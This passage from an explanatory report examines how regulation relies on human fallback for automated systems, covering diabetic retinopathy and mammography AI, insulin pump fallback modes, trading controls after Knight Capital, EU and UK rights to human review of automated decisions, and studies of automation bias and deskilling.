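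The human fallback is an eye doctor at another location, so the patient has to make the trip. In the trial, 33 of the 852 people with an expert grading got no result from the software, and ten of the 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to about 83 percent. Leaving them out is fair only if patients follow through on the referral, and many people with diabetes already skip eye exams. There is little evidence on what eye doctors find in patients with unreadable photographs, according to *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*.

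The referral also helps only when the software detects its own failure. It can detect a blurred photograph, but it could not identify the 25 people with disease whom it wrongly cleared. Like the woman who read that she could take ibuprofen, they had a clear answer and no reason to seek another opinion.

IDx-DR also screens for only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cups. In response, the FDA warned that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should have a separate check.

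Later companies had an easier path because the FDA could compare their products with one it had already authorized. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists cleared systems from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the same category. The companies have continued to run trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of the AEYE system, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

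### Insulin pumps when the sensor fails

For some devices, neither a standby clinician nor a later referral would be practical. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor on the skin to an insulin pump, and a controller adjusts the dose every few minutes, day and night. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness. In someone with type 1 diabetes, several hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. So if the sensor fails at 3 a.m., when the patient may be asleep, the pump can't simply stop.

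An FDA regulation for these controllers, section 862.1356, dates from the agency's authorization of Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019. The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. It must also test what happens if something else goes wrong during the gap, such as a blocked tube. The regulation does not dictate one response, and manufacturers have chosen different ones:

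| System | Response to missing sensor readings |
|---|---|
| Medtronic MiniMed 670G | Gives a fixed rate based on the patient's recent insulin needs for up to 90 minutes, then returns to manual mode |
| Tandem Control-IQ | After 20 minutes, returns to the rate already programmed for the patient |
| Insulet Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives the programmed rate or its own recent automated rate, whichever is lower |

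In each system, the pump first falls back on a simpler program. Once awake, the patient takes over the harder decisions, using a finger-prick test in place of the sensor. The simpler program has to be safe enough to run until the patient takes over, but it does not have to control glucose as well as the full system.

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 applies the same idea to any device that measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response. It calls for a fallback mode, a defined state the device enters when it can no longer control treatment normally, for instance because a sensor has failed. The manufacturer uses a risk analysis to decide what that state should be and how the device will alert the operator. Compliance is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognizes the standard, so a manufacturer can cite it in an application. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop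 devices, the FDA also recommends fallback modes and asks manufacturers to consider whether the operator will be ready to take over.

The right fallback state depends on the treatment. Sedasys could stop the propofol and let the patient wake up. An insulin pump usually has to keep delivering a modest dose, and a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing.

### Software that advises a clinician

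A manufacturer of decision-support software may not have to prove anything to the FDA if a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device.

To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily use. It must support a health professional's decision, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

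The FDA explains the last condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. The software or its labeling should state the intended use and patients, the information the software needs, and the data and studies that support it, and should explain in plain language how its method works. The software should also point out relevant information missing from the patient's record. A program that recommends an antibiotic might meet the condition if it displays the patient's test results and allergies and the treatment guideline it followed. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation in an emergency, when time is short and clinicians are more likely to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Software for urgent decisions therefore remains a device.

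The 2026 revision made the exemption broader in practice. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

The test is whether a clinician could check the recommendation, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually do, or that they catch errors when they do. The FAA makes a similar assumption when it lets an aircraft manufacturer count on pilots to respond to a clear warning. A doctor with 15 minutes for each patient may read the recommendation and skip the explanation. IDx-DR could not have used the exemption because it analyzes images, and it arguably reached the market with better evidence as a result.

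### Mammograms: one radiologist instead of two

Many European breast-screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women tested whether software could make the second reader unnecessary for most of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in the paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so a person still looked at every mammogram.

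The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of these are cancers the readers missed, so a rise would suggest that dropping the second reader had done harm. The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
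|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 12 percent lower, but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its condition of ruling out a 20 percent increase, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The 20 percent limit was a judgment about acceptable risk. At the Swedish rate, an increase of that size would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

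*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44.2 percent, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that an earlier interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no decline in cancer detection and a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups.

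This is strong evidence for replacing the two-reader rule with a system in which software sorts the examinations, one radiologist reads most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. It doesn't show that software could read mammograms alone. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists in that study, and AI with one radiologist did at least as well.

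Several Swedish regions have already adopted AI-supported reading, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. England is testing it on a larger scale first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the trial would involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

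### Patients and software outside the trial

A trial can justify removing the human on standby only for the kind of patient it included and the way its staff used the device. IDx-DR did much worse in a German diabetes hospital than in its trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it there on 875 patients in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, and only 63.4 percent got a diagnosis. Staff could not obtain the retinal photographs for about a tenth of the patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another quarter.

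The hospital used the system differently from the American clinics. Staff did not give patients drops to widen their pupils, which almost a quarter of the American participants had needed, and could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. The German patients also included people with known eye disease, for whom the FDA did not authorize IDx-DR. The study is therefore weak evidence against the American trial's accuracy figures. It does show that the conditions of use matter a great deal, because a clinic that worked this way would have to send more than a third of its patients to an eye doctor.

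Patients whose photographs were rejected had an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who got a diagnosis. Cataracts and small pupils, both more common with age, made failure more likely. When the pupil was less than 3 millimeters wide, the software could give a diagnosis for only 32 percent of patients.

The American trial showed a similar but smaller pattern. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex or race among people who got a result. But the trial had no complete result for about 12 percent of participants aged 65 or over, against 6 percent of younger ones, and for about 13 percent of Black participants, against 6 percent of white ones. These figures include failures of the expert grading as well as of the software. The paper reports no significant difference by race, yet the gap between Black and white participants, taken alone, is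 larger than chance would readily explain. A single accuracy figure does not show this kind of inequality because it leaves out everyone the system could not assess.

A regulator can partly address the problem by requiring results for each group and counting the people who get no answer. Small groups remain difficult to assess. The Swedish researchers found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports sensitivity of 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without. However, the trial tested one AI product in one country and did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

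Software also changes after its trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the mammography software, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, an apparent improvement because two radiologists would read more of those examinations. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. A screening program that installed the update would no longer be using exactly the system the trial tested.

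The FDA's rules for IDx-DR require a protocol that states how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change of that size needs a new submission to the agency. The agency can also require makers of insulin controllers to collect data after sales begin, partly to find rare harms that a trial would miss.

This kind of monitoring responds to failures more slowly than a person standing by. A nurse watching a sedated patient can act on a single failure as it happens, whereas a screening program has to wait for enough interval cancers to show a trend. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer rate just over three years later. In the meantime, radiologists may lose some of their skill at reading without AI, which would make it harder to go back to two human readers if the results were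 poor.

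## Finance: trading stops and the right to human review

Financial regulators require staff to monitor automated trading software as it runs and to be able to stop it. In consumer lending, a person may instead have to review a decision that software has already made. A trading fault can cost millions of dollars before anyone finds its cause, so regulators also require automatic limits that work even if nobody is watching. A wrongly refused loan usually does harm more slowly, and the lender can often still grant it, so there is time for a person to review the case.

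### Checking orders before they go out

Stock exchanges take orders from their members, most of them brokers. Many brokers let large customers, such as hedge funds, send orders by computer under the broker's identification code. Before 2010, some brokers did this without checking the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

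The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the checks have to come before an order reaches the market. Trading software could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, a faulty program that ran unnoticed for two minutes could send 120,000 orders. If each was for 300 shares at $20 a share, the orders would be worth $720 million.

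The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. If a customer has used $49 million of a $50 million limit, an order for another $2 million fails, whether or not anyone is watching. The rule also requires human oversight. Surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades, the firm must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

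The SEC lets each broker set the size of its limits, whereas the FAA publishes target probabilities for aircraft failures. A limit far above a firm's normal trading would stop very little. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, still finds firms that set unreasonable limits or cannot show how they chose them, according to its *Market Access Rule*. In June 2026, the SEC proposed a broad repeal of other stock-trading regulations, including conforming amendments to the market access rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

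European law goes into more detail about the people involved. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, covers trading in which software decides such things as an order's timing, price or quantity. The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6:

| Control | When it works | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
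| Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Before an order reaches the exchange | Software blocks the order |
| Execution throttle | After a set number of repeated executions | Software disables the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Live monitoring | Throughout trading, with alerts within five seconds | The trader in charge and a separate risk control team |
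| Kill function | In an emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its unfilled orders at once |

The throttle stops the software automatically, and a person then decides whether it may restart. That decision can wait until someone has found the fault. The kill function cancels unfilled orders but does not reverse completed trades. Firms also need a way to shut down the program sending the orders, and RTS 6 requires that they can do this without disrupting the market.

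### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares when a software fault nearly destroyed it. By then, the market access rule had applied for about a year. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight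 moved the code that counted the shares without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these messages before the opening. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

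When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without end. In *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De la Merced compared that morning's New York Stock Exchange trading with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limit, so whoever was watching had to know it. The screen's figures also became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

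Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order. After 45 minutes, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. At that average rate of almost $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about strange price swings in dozens of stocks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble finding the fault, and the exchange called several times before it decided to shut the firm off. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

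Knight had no procedures for such an incident and had not told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming customer orders now triggered it. The SEC does not say when this happened. Trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times the recent average, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15.

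The router had turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) put the cost at roughly $10 million a minute. The final loss was more than $460 million, well above Knight's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. Knight could not get most of the trades reversed because the exchange canceled only those at least 30 percent away from the opening price, which affected six of the 140 securities it reviewed. Knight survived because a group of investors put in $400 million for a majority stake. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

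Like the pilots of Air France 447, Knight's staff were present and had warnings, but could not work out the cause in time. They could have stopped everything without knowing the cause, which the pilots could not do. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms normally have a switch for this, and one said that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised him. If Knight had disconnected the router when the exchange called, it would probably have avoided most of the loss, but at $10 million a minute, the first five minutes alone could have cost about $50 million. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have blocked the orders much earlier, without a diagnosis.

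The law already required such a limit. When the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that they were enough. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Warnings that traders can click through

A warning that a trader can dismiss is a much weaker control than a limit. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the subsidiary £27.8 million.

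The order had set off 711 alerts, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. Only 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order outright. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without scrolling down to read past the first 18 alerts in a pop-up window. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole sale, but Citigroup's order-entry system had none.

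The mistake caused a brief crash in Nordic share prices, and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, then examined how firms check their orders. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as a useful addition. Traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own or avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. Firms should also compare the running total of child orders with the original order to catch loops like the one at Knight.

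ESMA also says that the head of a trading desk is not independent enough to monitor that desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them. FINRA recommends that employees who release an order from a soft block write down why, and that a supervisor check those reasons separately.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

EU law relies more on human review for decisions about individuals, such as loans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

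A company may still use such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" in Article 22 limits the protection. The article may not apply if a bank employee makes the final decision on each application, even if the employee nearly always agrees with the software. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent such avoidance in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

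The EU's Court of Justice decided a related case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked the bureau what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not the bureau, made the decision.

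The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe people no explanation, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one, because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer loan. The ruling may not cover lenders that give the score less weight, and an outsider would find it hard to tell how much weight a lender gives it.

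A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Without such an explanation, an applicant has little chance of finding a mistake for a reviewer to correct.

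### Newer rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids the difficulty with "solely". Its right to human intervention applies whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee also took part. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell her about any automated processing it used and about her right to a human assessment. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. EU countries had to apply it from November 20, 2026, so nobody yet knows how many borrowers will use the right.

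Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organizations make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any lawful ground, with tighter restrictions where they use sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Organizations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. UK law therefore now relies less on restricting automated decisions and more on people asking for a review.

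The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whether or not anyone complains. It classes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting fraud. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These rules do not require a person to look at every refusal, and Article 14 does not give applicants a right to a review.

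The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Algorithmic trading is not on the Act's high-risk list, as ESMA points out, so Article 14 does not apply to it. RTS 6 already imposes a stricter stop requirement on trading firms.

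### How often review changes the result

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because her credit file lists a debt she has already repaid. A reviewer who sees only the file and the score will find nothing wrong. To help her, the reviewer needs to see evidence the software did not have, such as her bank statement, and needs the power to approve the loan. The reviewer also needs enough time for each case and an employer that does not treat every disagreement with the software as a mistake.

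Courts have begun to ask for proof that human review is meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown their qualifications.

Poland offers an example of human review in name only. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job center staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon attributed this to staff who had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors or thought the computer was objective, though the low figure might also mean that the software was usually right. Poland abandoned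 the system in 2019. Experiments have also found that human reviewers tend to defer to software.

Nobody publishes regular figures on how many people use Article 22 or how many decisions change as a result. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of appeal. In 2011, the UK's main banks agreed to reconsider refused loans if small businesses appealed, and in the first year they reversed about 40 percent of the refusals they reviewed. In 2023, private Medicare insurers in the United States fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, according to the health research organization KFF. People appealed only 11.7 percent of these refusals, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those.

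Software did not make all of those decisions, and the people who appealed probably had better cases than those who did not, so the figures do not show how many of the other refusals were wrong. But they suggest that review can change many results when the reviewer has real power and new information. They also suggest that if people have to request a review, only a small share of those it could help may get one.

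Even a successful review is less useful if it comes late. If a bank reverses its refusal after two weeks, the woman can still get the loan, but she may have lost the car she wanted to buy or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. At Knight, a review that afternoon would have been too late, because other investors had already bought and sold the shares, and in all but a few stocks they were entitled to keep the trades.

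## How well people perform as the fallback

Regulators who require a human fallback assume that the person will notice when the machine fails and will then do better. Researchers have tested both assumptions on pilots, drivers, doctors and programmers. To take over successfully, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, act in time and then perform the task. If these steps were independent, someone who managed each one nine times in ten would succeed in only about two takeovers out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

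### Noticing a failure

People are much more likely to notice a failure when something alerts them to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote faulty code that failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

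Participants readily spotted the announced failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. One faulty program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Like the caption that lost the end of "can't", the code looked finished, so readers had no particular reason to doubt it.

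Automation bias makes silent errors harder to catch. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
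|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones but not with unaided reading, so some of those mammograms may have been difficult to rate anyway.

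*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 63.3 percent of unaided readings but only 23.3 percent of readings with AI. Very experienced readers called it clear in 63.3 percent of readings both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that experience removes the bias altogether. A false mark also gives the reader a particular spot to inspect, unlike an aneurysm that the AI misses.

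### Understanding what has failed

Some people notice that something is wrong but can't work out what it is. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made an altimeter lag, skewed a heading indicator and finally made every airspeed reading false.

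The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 failures. For the altimeter and the heading indicator, a working instrument elsewhere in the cockpit would have confirmed the fault, but only about two-thirds of the pilots were seen checking it. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and only nine diagnosed the heading fault.

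False airspeed readings also started the emergency on Air France 447. In the simulator, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Most correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. A normal crew might have done better, because the other pilot in the simulator was working with the researchers and offered no advice.

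The programmers had similar trouble. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but they tested something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognized what it meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without a relevant test, for a total of 28. A score based only on whether they had checked the code would have been above 90 percent.

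### Acting in time

Much of the research on timing concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers and defined takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

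That average is weak support for Boeing's four-second assumption for the 737 MAX. Some drivers take far longer, so a system designed around the average would give them too little time. The drivers also had an explicit request to take over, while the MAX pilots had to recognize the fault among several misleading warnings.

Drivers are only starting to regain control when they first move the wheel. Experiments have often allowed seven seconds in total, but Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of their surroundings, and another that found seven seconds too short for most drivers. Where researchers recommended a total, it was on average six seconds longer than the takeover time. But if the request comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

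These figures are for people already in the driver's seat. Someone who isn't already there needs longer, as Air France 447's captain did. A sleeping driver also needs more time, and the simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* gave 30 seconds' notice before stopping. An automatic stop gives some protection if the person is too slow, as the fallback rate on an insulin pump does.

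### Keeping the skill

Even a person who takes over in time may be out of practice. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognize abnormal situations.

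Casner and colleagues found a similar split among pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. Only two of the 16 practiced with all the flying aids off, yet when the group flew that way in the arrival phase, they strayed off course just once in 48 assignments. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen still knew how to tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

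Inattention may be part of the reason. The researchers asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The study had no comparison group of pilots who rarely used automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the loss of skill.

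The evidence from medicine is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

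The fall was statistically significant, but the patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou doubts that the statistical adjustment accounted for every difference. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes could have contributed to the fall.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers measured how often 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, across 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

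| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly once the AI was gone, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect may fade when doctors go back to working without it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a fallback worker, who may have to work without automation only occasionally.

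Okumura and colleagues also measured unaided examinations while AI was in use, but found no decline. An editorial on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". The study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. Together, these studies suggest that working with AI risks a loss of skill but doesn't make it inevitable.

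### Doing better than the machine

Even a skilled and attentive person may not improve on the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on very different tasks. On average, the two together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

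When people were better at the task than the AI, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, AI identified birds with 73 percent accuracy, people with 81 percent and the two together with 90 percent. AI was also 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were only 55 percent accurate, and the two together were 69 percent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

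Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This raises a problem for the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so adding a person would probably worsen the results on more tasks now. But in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is more like approving its work than taking over when it fails. A fallback person has to do better than the machine only in the cases where it fails, not on average, provided the person can recognize those cases.

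*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human review as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer can miss a real fault or see one that isn't there. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but also wrongly changes 3 percent of the 900 correct answers. That removes 50 errors and adds 27, so the review is worthwhile. If better software gets only 40 wrong, the same reviewer removes 20 errors and adds about 29, which is worse than having no reviewer.

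In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. For the reviewer in the example, the break-even point is a software error rate of about 57 in 1,000. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, it may be worth accepting more errors overall to catch a few more cancers.

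### False security and misplaced blame

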